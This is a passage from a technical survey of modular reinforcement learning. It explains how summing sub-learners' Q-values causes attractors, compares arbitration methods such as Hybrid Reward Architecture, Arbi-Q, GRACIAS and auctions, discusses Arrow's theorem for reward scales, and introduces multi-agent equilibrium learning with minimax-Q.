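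$$\max_a \sum_j w_j Q_j(x_j,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_a Q_j(x_j,a)$$

Here $x_j$ is what advisor *j* sees and $w_j$ is its weight. The paper proves that a state is an attractor exactly when the system would choose to stay there if it could. A state can be an attractor even if no action keeps the system there, because the system may instead circulate among several attractors without ever reaching a goal.

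Their second example is a navigation task. An agent has one fruit directly to its north, one to its east and one to its west, and a wall to its south. It can't move diagonally. If it goes north, it eats that fruit at once, and each of the other two fruits is then two steps away. If it walks into the wall, it stays put and loses a turn. Leaving out a factor of γ that both expressions share, the sums are

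$$\text{north: } 1 + 2\gamma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{wall: } 3\gamma$$

Moving into the wall has the larger sum whenever γ is above 0.5 and below 1. At γ = 0.9 the sums are 2.62 for north and 2.7 for the wall, so the agent walks into the wall again and again. At γ = 0.4 they are 1.32 and 1.2, so it goes north and eats the fruit. The agent can't get 2.7 at γ = 0.9, because its best plan is to collect the fruits one after another, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 ≈ 2.47.

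Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors if no action is worse for any advisor than losing a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition if each advisor is responsible for one job, because working on another job only delays its own. Navigation doesn't meet it, since a step towards one fruit is often a step away from another. For a deterministic navigation task, they prove that a state is not an attractor if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of actions. With four directions, the limit is 1/3. An agent can get stuck only if one of its actions keeps it in place, which raises the limit to 1/2, the threshold in the three-fruit example.

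### Three ways to predict the next action

The error lies in the advisor's assumption about how the next action will be chosen. Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions. An egocentric advisor assumes that it will choose the next action itself, as in Q-learning. An agnostic advisor assumes that every action is equally likely. An empathic advisor assumes that the next action will be the one with the largest sum of the advisors' values, which is the action the arbitrator will take. This method is close to Sarsa, but Sarsa's next action can also be a random exploratory move.

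In the two-goal example with γ = 0.9, the three assumptions give these values:

| Assumption | First advisor's value for waiting | Second advisor's value for waiting | Sum | Sum for going to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.8** | 1 |
| Agnostic | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | **1** |
| Empathic, arbitrator will choose the first goal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | **1** |

Only the empathic sum equals the true value of waiting one step and then acting. The agnostic sum is too low but still ranks the actions correctly.

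Agnostic advisors avoid attractors because they average over actions instead of taking a maximum, and averaging gives the same result whether it is done before or after the advisors' values are added. The summed values are therefore the exact values of moving at random under the total reward. An agent that picks the action with the highest summed value does better than a random agent, but it may do much worse than an optimal one. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge. Suppose it is one cell long with water on both sides, reaching the far bank is worth 1, and falling in is worth -1. Two of the four moves from the bridge lead into the water and only one leads across, so the agent stays on the near bank, although it could safely walk straight across.

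Egocentric and agnostic advisors can learn from a small part of the state because they don't need to know what the arbitrator will do. Their values converge as long as each advisor's view is enough to predict its next view and reward. The empathic system converges to the optimal policy for the total reward if every advisor sees the full state. When advisors see only part of it, each has to guess the arbitrator's choice from what it sees, and this convergence is no longer guaranteed.

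Laroche and colleagues tested all three in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with 76 positions. Each of 75 positions starts with a 50% chance of holding a fruit, and two ghosts move at random. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and contact with a ghost loses 10. The game ends when all the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but a fruit advisor needs only Pac-Boy's 76 possible positions, and a ghost advisor needs only the 5,776 combinations of his position and the ghost's. An average of 39.5 advisors are active at the start of a game.

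| Advisors | Guarantee | Weakness | Result in Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric, γ = 0.9 | converges with partial states | waits in attractors | barely better than the weaker baseline |
| Egocentric, γ = 0.4 | converges with partial states | almost ignores distant rewards | near-optimal, slightly faster to train than empathic |
| Agnostic, γ = 0.9 | converges with partial states | avoids places where random moves are dangerous | good, but rarely eats all the fruit |
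| Empathic, γ = 0.9 | optimal with full states only | no guarantee with partial states | near-optimal, sometimes slow with the last fruits |

With egocentric advisors and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy walked to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. He dodged it perfectly, because avoiding a ghost caused no conflict. The weaker baseline was a linear Q-learner with the same input as the advisors. A deep Q-network (DQN), a single neural network trained to predict Q-values, did better but was still far from optimal.

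Lowering γ to 0.4 stopped the waiting and made the agent always head for the nearest fruit, which happens to be a good strategy in this maze. However, a reward five steps away then counts for only 0.01 of its value, compared with 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Laroche and colleagues showed the drawback by adding random noise to every advisor's reward. The empathic system outperformed the egocentric one even when the empathic system's noise had 100 times the variance. They never saw the empathic values fail to converge, but this was one small game, and there is still no guarantee of convergence.

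Training on incorrect values can still lead to better play when examples are few. In a separate experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 examples from a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits. The correct values, which depend on the best order for collecting the fruit, would have led to better play if the network had learned them perfectly. With so few examples, though, it played better when trained on the simpler egocentric values, and better still when it predicted each fruit's value separately.

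### Ms. Pac-Man

The same laboratory used a large system of this kind to play Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest games in a standard set of Atari tests. The player eats pellets and bonus fruits in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave each of the game's more than 150 pellets, fruits and ghosts its own reward function.

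For each position that Ms. Pac-Man visits, the system creates a learner that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how readily she would reach it by moving at random (the agnostic assumption). To value an object, it takes the values of the learner for the object's current position and multiplies them by a hand-set number, such as 10 for a pellet, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one. The arbitrator then adds up the results for each action. The system created nearly 1,800 learners for the game's four maps. Each handles about 1,000 states, while the full game has about 10⁷⁷, so simple tables were enough.

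With a plain sum, the system needed 50 steps of random values at the start of each game to stop it repeating the same bad route. Its score climbed to about 10,000 points and then began to fall. When only a few pellets were left, they added little to any action's total, while each ghost could subtract up to 1,000, so Ms. Pac-Man avoided the ghosts and didn't finish the level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined value of all the point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghosts' multiplier to −10. The last pellet then counts as much as a hundred pellets did earlier. The rescaling is a sensible way to finish levels, but the values no longer add up to the value of one fixed total reward. The researchers also added a bonus for actions that the system had rarely tried.

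The final scores, taken from the best of several settings, were far higher than those of earlier systems. "Fixed start" means that every game begins the same way, and "random start" means that the player begins from a position in a human game. A3C is a deep learning method that trains a single policy on the total score.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
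| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning system | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with raw pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

Van Seijen and colleagues trained the new system for about 150 million frames and ran A3C for 800 million. A program first extracts the position of every object, so the new system doesn't have to learn from the raw screen. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, they gave A3C the same positions, and its scores hardly changed.

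That rules out one form of built-in knowledge, but the system had others. Its designers decided that a pellet's value depends only on how easily Ms. Pac-Man can reach its position, and they set the multipliers by hand. No baseline had all of this help, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the reward. A simpler experiment, in a 10-by-10 grid with five fruits, gives cleaner evidence. The split system clearly outperformed a DQN with an identical network. Removing the inputs irrelevant to each fruit improved the split system further but made the DQN worse. Splitting the reward therefore helps in itself, and it also lets the designer use knowledge that a single learner couldn't exploit.

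Van Seijen and colleagues also report a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display. To get it, they added a component that recorded any sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, and replayed it when the same level came up again. This works because the game is deterministic when it always starts the same way. Because the score depended on replaying moves, it is little evidence of how well adding up values works.

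### Correct values for each part

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) objected that the standard Hybrid Reward Architecture, in which each part learns by Q-learning, can end up with an arbitrarily poor policy even after unlimited training. The Ms. Pac-Man system instead used values that assumed random moves, so it avoided attractors but was generally guaranteed only to do better than random play.

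They demonstrated the failure in a small grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasures. An episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, falls off a cliff or meets the monster. A separate part learns the value of each kind of object. When the agent stood directly below a treasure, it should have moved up to take it, but it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure would end the episode, so the gold part's value for that move was zero. For bumping into the wall, the gold part's value was based on the agent fetching the gold next, while the treasure part's value was based on it taking the treasure next. The sum therefore counted both rewards, just as it counted both goals for waiting in the example of Laroche and colleagues.

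Juozapaitis and colleagues repaired the rule by making all parts evaluate the same next action. The system first finds the action with the largest sum in the next state,

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

and then moves each part's value $Q_c(s,a)$ towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+)$. This is the empathic rule. Laroche and colleagues had shown that the sum settles on the optimal values if every advisor sees the full state. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved, for tables and full states, that each part's own values also converge to that part's true share of the optimal policy's return. The difficulty is that the parts chase a moving target while the best action is still changing. Their proof shows that this stops after a finite number of updates, and from then on each part is only evaluating a fixed policy. The proof needs the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

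In the grid, the repaired method and a Sarsa version both learned the best policy, but the Hybrid Reward Architecture did not. The result was similar in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose reward has separate parts for crashing, landing safely, fuel, and features of the flight such as speed and angle. The repaired method and the Sarsa version learned to land safely and consistently, while the Hybrid Reward Architecture got steadily worse during training.

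Accurate values for each part also show how the arbitrator settled a conflict. Suppose firing the lander's main engine is better than doing nothing by 30 for avoiding a crash and by 5 for keeping upright, but worse by 8 for fuel and by 2 for speed. The disadvantages total 10, so the advantage in avoiding a crash is enough to outweigh them. Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that is greater than all the disadvantages combined, so they would explain the choice by that one advantage. Such an explanation can mislead when the parts use Q-learning, because their values don't describe what the system will do.

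*Strategy Masking* (2025) splits an agent's value into parts, each representing the expected benefit of one kind of behaviour. A user can control the agent's behaviour, during training or afterwards, by hiding some of the parts when the agent chooses its actions. If the agent used the empathic rule, hiding a part after training leaves values that were learned as if that part would still influence later choices, so they describe a policy the agent no longer follows.

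### One learner for each bodily need

In the systems described so far, the designer split up an existing reward, but an animal's needs are separate to begin with, since food doesn't relieve thirst. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) asked whether an agent with several needs learns better from one combined reward or from a separate reward for each need.

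Their simulated agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has four internal levels, such as water or sugar, that should each stay at 5. The levels start at 0.5 and fall by 0.004 per step, and each rises when the agent moves to a place with the matching resource. If the agent stays where one resource is plentiful, the other three levels keep falling. It sees the resources in the nine cells around it and its own four levels, and it learns in a single run of 30,000 steps.

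One version of the agent was a single DQN. The other had four DQNs, one for each need, and took the action with the largest sum of Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the same input. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for both because the single network did best with it. This was fair to the baseline, but the low discount factor may also have helped the four networks, which learned by Q-learning and could have fallen into attractors at a higher value.

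The two agents differed most clearly in how much exploration they needed. Both sometimes moved at random, and Dulberg and colleagues varied how long it took for the share of random moves to fall from 100% to 1%. The single network kept improving as they lengthened this period, up to 10,000 steps. The length made almost no difference to the four networks, which did as well as the best single networks or better even with only 1% random moves practically from the start. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when one network dominates, the others learn from wherever it takes the agent. While the agent looks for water, the food network learns about places that its own values would not have led the agent to visit. The same thing happens in any system where several learners share a body and learn from each other's choices.

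Halfway through some runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, a value the agent had never encountered. The four-network agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-network agent let them drift, with no clear recovery. They take this as evidence that separate learners are more robust.

The reward formulas suggest a less interesting explanation. If $d_i$ is the distance of level *i* from 5, the single network's reward is the amount by which the following quantity falls in one step:

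$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

Each separate network's reward is the drop in its own $d_i^2$. If one level is off by 1 and the others are at 5, correcting it earns a reward of 1 under both formulas. With the fourth level stuck at 20, $d_4$ is 15, and the same correction lowers *D* only from 225.002 to 225, so the single network gets about 0.002 while the separate network still gets 1. The disturbance removed almost all of the single network's reward for looking after the other needs. A fairer test would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

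The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. It suggests more broadly that the advantages of separate learners in a complex, changing world may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". The simulations make this idea plausible, but they don't test it on people.

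All four networks in the 2022 study received the same input and differed only in their rewards. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) instead uses learners that share a reward but sense different parts of the world. Simulated robots collect items and must avoid bumping into each other. Each robot has eight sensors, each with its own learner, which recommends a direction whenever another robot comes close but reports no values. An arbitrator called the council gives each recommended direction a high weight and the neighbouring directions a lower one, adds up the weights, and picks the robot's direction at random according to the totals.

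The eight learners need to store only 16 states in total, while a single learner needs 256. This matters for small robots, some of which have only 2 kilobytes of memory. Shtossel and Kaminka compared the two designs with groups of 4 to 36 robots, and neither was better in every case. In an arena with the base in the middle, all methods were about equal with up to 12 robots, and the single learner began to do better at around 28. With the base in a corner, the eight learners did better in small groups but worse in crowded ones. In an arena with two bases, they did better than random movement but worse than a standard collision-avoidance program that doesn't learn.

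Shtossel and Kaminka first used a reward that accounted for the time the rest of the group lost to a robot's collisions. When they replaced it with one based only on the robot's own time, the single learner collected far fewer items, but the eight learners did almost as well as before. The researchers cannot yet explain the difference.

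## Learners with reward scales that cannot be compared: the rabbit and the wolf

Adding up Q-values works best when one designer has split a single reward into parts, because the parts then share a unit. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to combine learners written by different people. They were building reinforcement learning into a programming language and hoped that programmers could reuse each other's learners unchanged. In each earlier system of this kind, a single team had written all the learners and given them comparable rewards.

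### A rabbit with two learners

Simpkins and Isbell took their test world from Sprague and Ballard, who devised GM-Sarsa. A rabbit, a wolf and a piece of food occupy a 5-by-5 grid, and the rabbit moves north, south, east or west at each step. When the rabbit eats the food, a new piece appears elsewhere. If the wolf catches the rabbit, the rabbit starts again in another square.

The rabbit has two learners. The food learner ignores the wolf and the wolf learner ignores the food, so each has to tell apart only 625 states, while a single learner would have to tell apart 25³ = 15,625. The food learner gains 1 when the rabbit eats and loses 0.1 on every other step. The wolf learner loses 1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and gains 0.1 on every other step.

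Suppose a programmer replaces the wolf learner with someone else's version, whose rewards are ten times larger. On its own, the new learner would behave exactly like the old one. The sum changes, though, as these made-up Q-values show for a state where the wolf is still some way off:

| | Go to the food | Back away from the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Food learner | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wolf learner | 0.4 | 0.5 |
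| Sum | **1.2** | 1.1 |
| Sum with the new wolf learner | 4.8 | **5.6** |

The rabbit now backs away from a wolf that it could safely ignore, and it goes hungry. It can also make the opposite mistake. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) works through a case where the wolf stands between the rabbit and the food. When the rewards are comparable, the learners' values sum to 0.4 for moving towards the wolf and 1.57 for moving away (with one arithmetic slip corrected). If the food learner's rewards are ten times larger, the sums are 7.6 and 7.15, and the rabbit walks into the wolf.

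To measure the effect, Simpkins and Isbell scored the rabbit 1 for each step on which it ate, 0 for each step on which the wolf caught it, and 0.5 for every other step. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower average score.

The choice of score makes this result less surprising than it sounds:

| Event | Sum of the two rewards | Sum, wolf learner × 10 | Score |
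|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit eats | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf catches rabbit | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |

In the first and last columns, being caught is exactly as bad as a meal is good, compared with an uneventful step. The original rewards therefore gave GM-Sarsa the same objective as the score, in different units. After the change, being caught was ten times as bad as a meal was good, so GM-Sarsa's objective no longer matched the score. Its behaviour may have been quite sensible under the new rewards.

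### The impossibility theorem

No rule for combining Q-values can ignore the learners' scales without giving up something else that a designer would want. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, reached this result by applying Kenneth Arrow's famous theorem about voting, with learners as the voters and actions as the candidates. The arbitrator takes the learners' Q-values in a state and ranks the actions. Ideally, it would meet five conditions:

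- Universality: it can handle any set of learners, whatever their Q-values.
- Unanimity: if every learner prefers action A to action B, it ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: its ranking of A and B depends only on the learners' values for A and B, not on their values for some third action.
- Scale invariance: changing the scale of one learner's Q-values does not affect its choice.
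- No dictator: no learner gets its way all the time.

If there are three or more actions, no arbitrator meets all five conditions. The theorem requires scale invariance to cover a learner's zero as well as its unit, so adding a constant to all of a learner's values must also make no difference.

The conflict begins with scale invariance and independence. If a learner values A more than B, changing the unit and zero can turn those two values into 1 and 0, whatever the size of the gap. The arbitrator therefore can't tell a strong preference from a weak one from these two values alone. It could compare the gap with the learner's value for a third action, but independence rules that out. The arbitrator can use only which of the two actions each learner prefers.

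Now suppose the rabbit's learners have these preferences:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food learner | A | B | C |
| Wolf learner | B | C | A |

The two learners disagree about A and B. Suppose the arbitrator follows the food learner and ranks A above B. Both learners prefer B to C, so the arbitrator must also rank B above C, and therefore A above C. But the wolf learner prefers C to A, so the arbitrator has followed the food learner on that pair too. By independence, it must do so however the learners rank B. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that the arbitrator follows the food learner in every disagreement, which makes the food learner a dictator. If the arbitrator had followed the wolf learner on A and B, the wolf learner would be the dictator, and ranking A and B equally leads to a contradiction. Arrow's theorem extends this result to any number of learners.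 The argument needs at least three actions. With only two, a majority vote meets all five conditions.

The theorem applies only to fixed rules that use the learners' Q-values and no other information. It does not show that such a rule will do badly in any particular task.

### What each rule gives up

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Largest sum of Q-values | scale invariance |
| Smallest worst loss, which W-learning approximates | scale invariance and independence |
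| Largest sum after normalising each learner's values | independence |
| Nash product | invariance to each learner's zero |
| Always obeying the same learner | no dictator |

A designer who writes all the learners can also give up universality, by admitting only learners that share a scale.

If the arbitrator normalises each learner's values before adding them, its choice between two actions can depend on the value of a third. Suppose it rescales each learner's values in a state so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1. The food learner values A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and the wolf learner values them at 1, 5 and 0. The normalised sums are 1.2 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, so the arbitrator chooses B. If the food learner's value for C rises from 0 to 1, its normalised value for B falls from 0.33 to 0. The sums become 1.2, 1 and 0, and the arbitrator chooses A, even though neither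 learner's values for A or B have changed and C has the lowest sum in both cases.

Researchers still use normalisation, including for single learners with several rewards. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a judge model on four rewards, normalises each one separately, and gives more weight to those further from their targets. Normalising stops a reward from dominating merely because its numbers are large, but someone has to choose the targets.

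The Nash product doesn't depend on the units of the rewards, but it needs a no-agreement point, which is the outcome if the learners don't agree. A car can stay parked, but the rabbit has to move at every step, so the designer would have to invent an outcome for it, and that choice could affect which learner the result favors.

### Arbi-Q: learning whom to obey

According to Simpkins and Isbell, Bhat and colleagues recommended a "benevolent dictator", a special module that chooses between the others, but did not say how it should work. Arbi-Q fills this gap with an arbitrator that is itself a reinforcement learner and has a reward of its own. At each step:

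1. The arbitrator observes the state and picks a learner, usually the one that it values most highly in that state.
2. The chosen learner picks an action, and the rabbit carries it out.
3. The arbitrator receives its own reward and updates its value for having picked that learner.
4. Every learner receives its own reward and updates its Q-value for the action.

The arbitrator does not use the learners' Q-values. Multiplying a learner's rewards by ten does not change which action it ranks highest, so the arbitrator's choice need not change either. The design closely resembles the hierarchical Q-learning that Humphrys tested in his house robot, where another Q-learner also chose between the learners' proposals. Simpkins and Isbell put it to a new use, making learners with different reward scales interchangeable.

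In the rabbit's world, Arbi-Q's scores were similar to GM-Sarsa's and did not fall when the wolf learner's rewards were multiplied by ten. Arbi-Q did equally well when the learners used Q-learning instead of Sarsa. Q-learning's overestimates harm a system that adds the learners' values together, but Arbi-Q uses each learner's values only to find that learner's highest-valued action.

Simpkins and Isbell say that relaxing the no-dictator condition lets Arbi-Q keep the other four. This is true within a single state, where one learner controls the rabbit. Another learner may take control in the next state, and the arbitrator decides when to switch using its own reward, which is information the theorem's arbitrators don't have.

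Because the rabbit always takes the action preferred by one learner, it can't choose a compromise that neither learner ranks first. The arbitrator may also need the whole state as input. With two learners to choose between, its table then has 31,250 entries, compared with 62,500 for a single learner with four actions. This is only a modest reduction for a method meant partly to avoid large state spaces.

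### GRACIAS: learning how much each learner counts

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the advantages of both methods. Their system, GRACIAS, adds up Q-values as GM-Sarsa does, but its arbitrator first gives each learner a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. The rabbit then takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

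The arbitrator receives a global reward for the result and learns which weights lead to the most reward in the long run. Each learner still learns from its own reward. If all the weights are equal, this is a plain sum. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, a single learner controls the rabbit, as in Arbi-Q.

In the first example above, a weight of 0.1 for the new wolf learner and 1 for the food learner would restore the original sums of 1.2 and 1.1. However, if someone multiplies a learner's rewards after the arbitrator has learned its weights, the weights will be wrong until the arbitrator adjusts them, whereas Arbi-Q's choices would stay the same.

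The arbitrator's task also keeps changing during training, because the same weights can lead to a different action once the Q-values change. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the learners update faster than the arbitrator, so that it works with Q-values that have almost settled. They prove that the system converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall, if the learners store their Q-values in tables and standard technical assumptions hold.

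They tested GRACIAS in three environments, which were a version of the rabbit's world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. They compared it with GM-Q, which adds up the values of Q-learning subagents, with Arbi-Q, and with a single deep network trained on the global reward. When the reward scales were badly matched, GM-Q settled on poor policies in all three environments. The scales didn't affect Arbi-Q, but it learned slowly and also ended up with poor policies. GRACIAS learned faster than both and found good policies. The single network eventually did about as well as GRACIAS but needed more experience.

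Arbi-Q's poor result in the rabbit's world seems to contradict the earlier experiment. Gupta and colleagues explain that the wolf in their version follows the rabbit almost all the time. If the food learner controls the rabbit in any state, its choice doesn't take the wolf into account and the rabbit may die, but if the wolf learner is always in control, the rabbit doesn't look for food. The wolf learner gives equal value to all moves that avoid immediate death, so when the learners' values are added together, a small weight on the food learner is enough to select the safe move that leads to food. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that Arbi-Q had needed orders of magnitude more training than GM-Sarsa in the 2019 experiment.

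The comparison between GM-Q's good and bad results is partly circular. Gupta and colleagues searched many combinations of reward sizes and called a combination comparable if GM-Q did about as well with it as the single network did. For the test with badly matched rewards, they deliberately picked a combination on which GM-Q did badly. Better evidence for GRACIAS is that it did well in both tests and with five different sets of reward scales in the rabbit's world. In Qbert, GM-Q failed to learn a good policy even in the comparable setting. Gupta and colleagues think this is because a learner's importance varies between states, which no fixed scaling can capture.

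GRACIAS also learned faster when one of the learners was already trained, which would help a programmer who reuses old learners. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to skills trained on unknown reward functions, whose scales nobody could align by hand. Each skill assigns a probability to every action. These probabilities add up to 1, so the skills' outputs are on a common scale, though a high probability doesn't necessarily mean that the choice of action has a large effect on reward. A selector picks one skill or blends several with learned weights.

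### Bidding for the right to act

An auction might seem to need no central arbitrator, since the learners themselves decide how much to offer for control. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, designed a system in which each learner can do only one thing, such as move left, and bids in every state for the right to do it. The highest bidder acts but pays only the second-highest bid. It receives the reward from the environment, plus the discounted value of the winning bid in the next state. If $b_t$ is the highest bid at step *t* and $b'_t$ the second-highest, the winner's profit is

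$$r_t + \gamma\, b_{t+1} - b'_t$$

In effect, the winner buys the current state, changes it, and sells the result to the next winner. Suppose one learner can open a door, another can then walk through it to a goal worth 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The second learner should bid 0.8 once the door is open. Opening the door is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the first learner, which should bid that much. The reward at the goal reaches the first learner even though it received nothing from the environment.

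The second-price rule makes it safe to bid honestly, because a winner's bid does not affect what it pays, but the rule still allows bad equilibria. Suppose one learner's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither gains by changing its bid. An inflated bid also misleads the previous winner, which receives the highest bid as its payment. Chang and colleagues therefore give every learner a clone that can take the same action. At the intended equilibrium, the learner and its clone bid the same amount, so the winner pays its full bid, which is also the amount the previous winner receives. Chang and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every learner to bid the optimal Q-value of its action for the whole system, but not that the learners will always find this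 equilibrium.

In a simple test with four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the cloned learners' bids came closest to these values and produced the best overall policy. In a longer task with a single reward at the end of a chain of states, systems without clones failed to find the best policy. In another test, the learners controlled skills trained in advance, in an environment with two rooms, a door and two coloured goals. When the researchers moved the reward from one goal to the other, the auction adapted much faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills.

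These learners are selfish, but their objectives aren't separate in the way the rabbit's are, because all the money in the auction ultimately comes from one environment reward. Every bid is therefore in the same units. If the food learner and the wolf learner each bid in units of their own reward, the one with the larger numbers would win too often, as it does with a sum.

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) gives each objective its own policy. Each policy proposes an action and a bid up to a fixed maximum, and the winner controls the agent for a set number of steps. To discourage exaggerated bids, the system penalises either the winner's bid or everyone's. The maximum limits how far one policy can outbid the others, but the scale of rewards can still affect which policy wins. If the penalty is subtracted from a policy's own reward, multiplying that reward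 by ten makes the penalty for the same bid a tenth as large relative to the reward.

### Who writes the arbitrator's reward

Arbi-Q and GRACIAS both depend on a reward that someone has to write for the whole agent. In the rabbit's world, Simpkins and Isbell trained the arbitrator on the same score they used to judge the result. In that score, one meal is enough to make up for being caught once. The designer still has to make this judgement, although the learners' own rewards no longer have to contain it. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge this, saying that the arbitrator's reward "encodes the tradeoffs between modules" and that food may matter more to some rabbits.

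Arbi-Q therefore solves the engineering problem and moves the problem of comparing objectives to the arbitrator. This is useful because the trade-off is now in one place, where a programmer can see and change it. Learners with the same purpose also become interchangeable, so a programmer can swap in a wolf learner with different reward units without rewriting the food learner or the arbitrator's reward.

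Adding a new purpose is harder. Simpkins's thesis includes a rabbit that also has to find a mate. If the arbitrator's reward still counted only meals and wolves, it would select the mating learner's actions only when they happened to help with food or safety. To reward mating as well, the programmer would have to decide how many meals it is worth, which is the same kind of comparison that made summing difficult.

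Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the agent pursues each goal, or imagining the reward as the score in a video game, but they admit that designers need better techniques. *MLREF* (2026) builds a reward for a single learner from reusable modules whose outputs differ in size. A language model proposes weights for the modules. Because its proposals are inconsistent from one round to the next, *MLREF* combines them with a measure of how closely each module's reward followed the agent's performance during training. The trade-off then depends partly on the language model's proposals and partly on a performance measure that someone still has to choose.

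## Separate players on a grid: learning an equilibrium

Two separate robots in the same room have no arbitrator to settle their conflicts. This situation is a Markov game, and in such games researchers have usually aimed for an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Between 1994 and 2003 they developed four variants of Q-learning to find an equilibrium, and tested them mostly on small grids.

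### Why ordinary Q-learning loses its guarantee

Q-learning converges for a single agent because the environment stays the same. Going left in a given state has the same results on average today and next week, so more experience gives a better estimate of that action's value. When a second agent is also learning, the results of going left can change as that agent changes its behavior.

In a penalty kick, the shooter picks a side and the keeper dives to a side at the same moment. The shooter gets 1 if the keeper dives the wrong way and 0 otherwise. As long as the keeper dives right, the shooter's Q-value for kicking left rises towards 1. The keeper then learns to dive left, the shooter's value for left falls, the shooter switches to the right, and the keeper follows. Each of the shooter's estimates is roughly correct for the keeper's recent dives but becomes wrong within a few kicks because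 the keeper is learning too.

Independent learners can still do well without a theoretical guarantee. For example, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program became very strong in the early 1990s by playing against itself. But the theory of Q-learning doesn't explain when this will work.

Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager identified two faults in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a critical survey from 2003. An independent learner has one Q-value for each of its own actions, although the result also depends on the other agents' actions. It also values the next state by its highest Q-value there, although it can't choose what the others will do. The first fault is easy to correct by giving agent *i* a Q-value for every joint action $\vec a$, meaning every combination of the agents' actions:

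$$Q_i(s,\vec a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_i(s,\vec a) + \eta\,\big[r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

$V_i(s')$ is the value of the next state, and it replaces the maximum used in ordinary Q-learning. The four algorithms differ in how they calculate it.

### Minimax-Q and a game of soccer

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, considered two agents with exactly opposite rewards, which makes the game zero-sum. His algorithm, minimax-Q, values a state by the most that the agent can guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent:

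$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o)$$

Here *o* is the opponent's action and π gives the probability of each of the agent's own actions. In the penalty kick, always kicking left guarantees nothing, since the keeper can always dive left. Kicking to each side half the time guarantees 0.5 on average whatever the keeper does, so the state is worth 0.5. The agent finds the best probabilities by linear programming, which it must repeat at every learning step.

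Littman tested the algorithm on a two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and the game carries them out in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and loses the ball. A goal is worth one point. A defender can forever block an attacker who always makes the same move in a given position, so a good attacker has to be unpredictable.

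He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. He then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner, called a challenger, to beat it. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

| Policy and training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-written program | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
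| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

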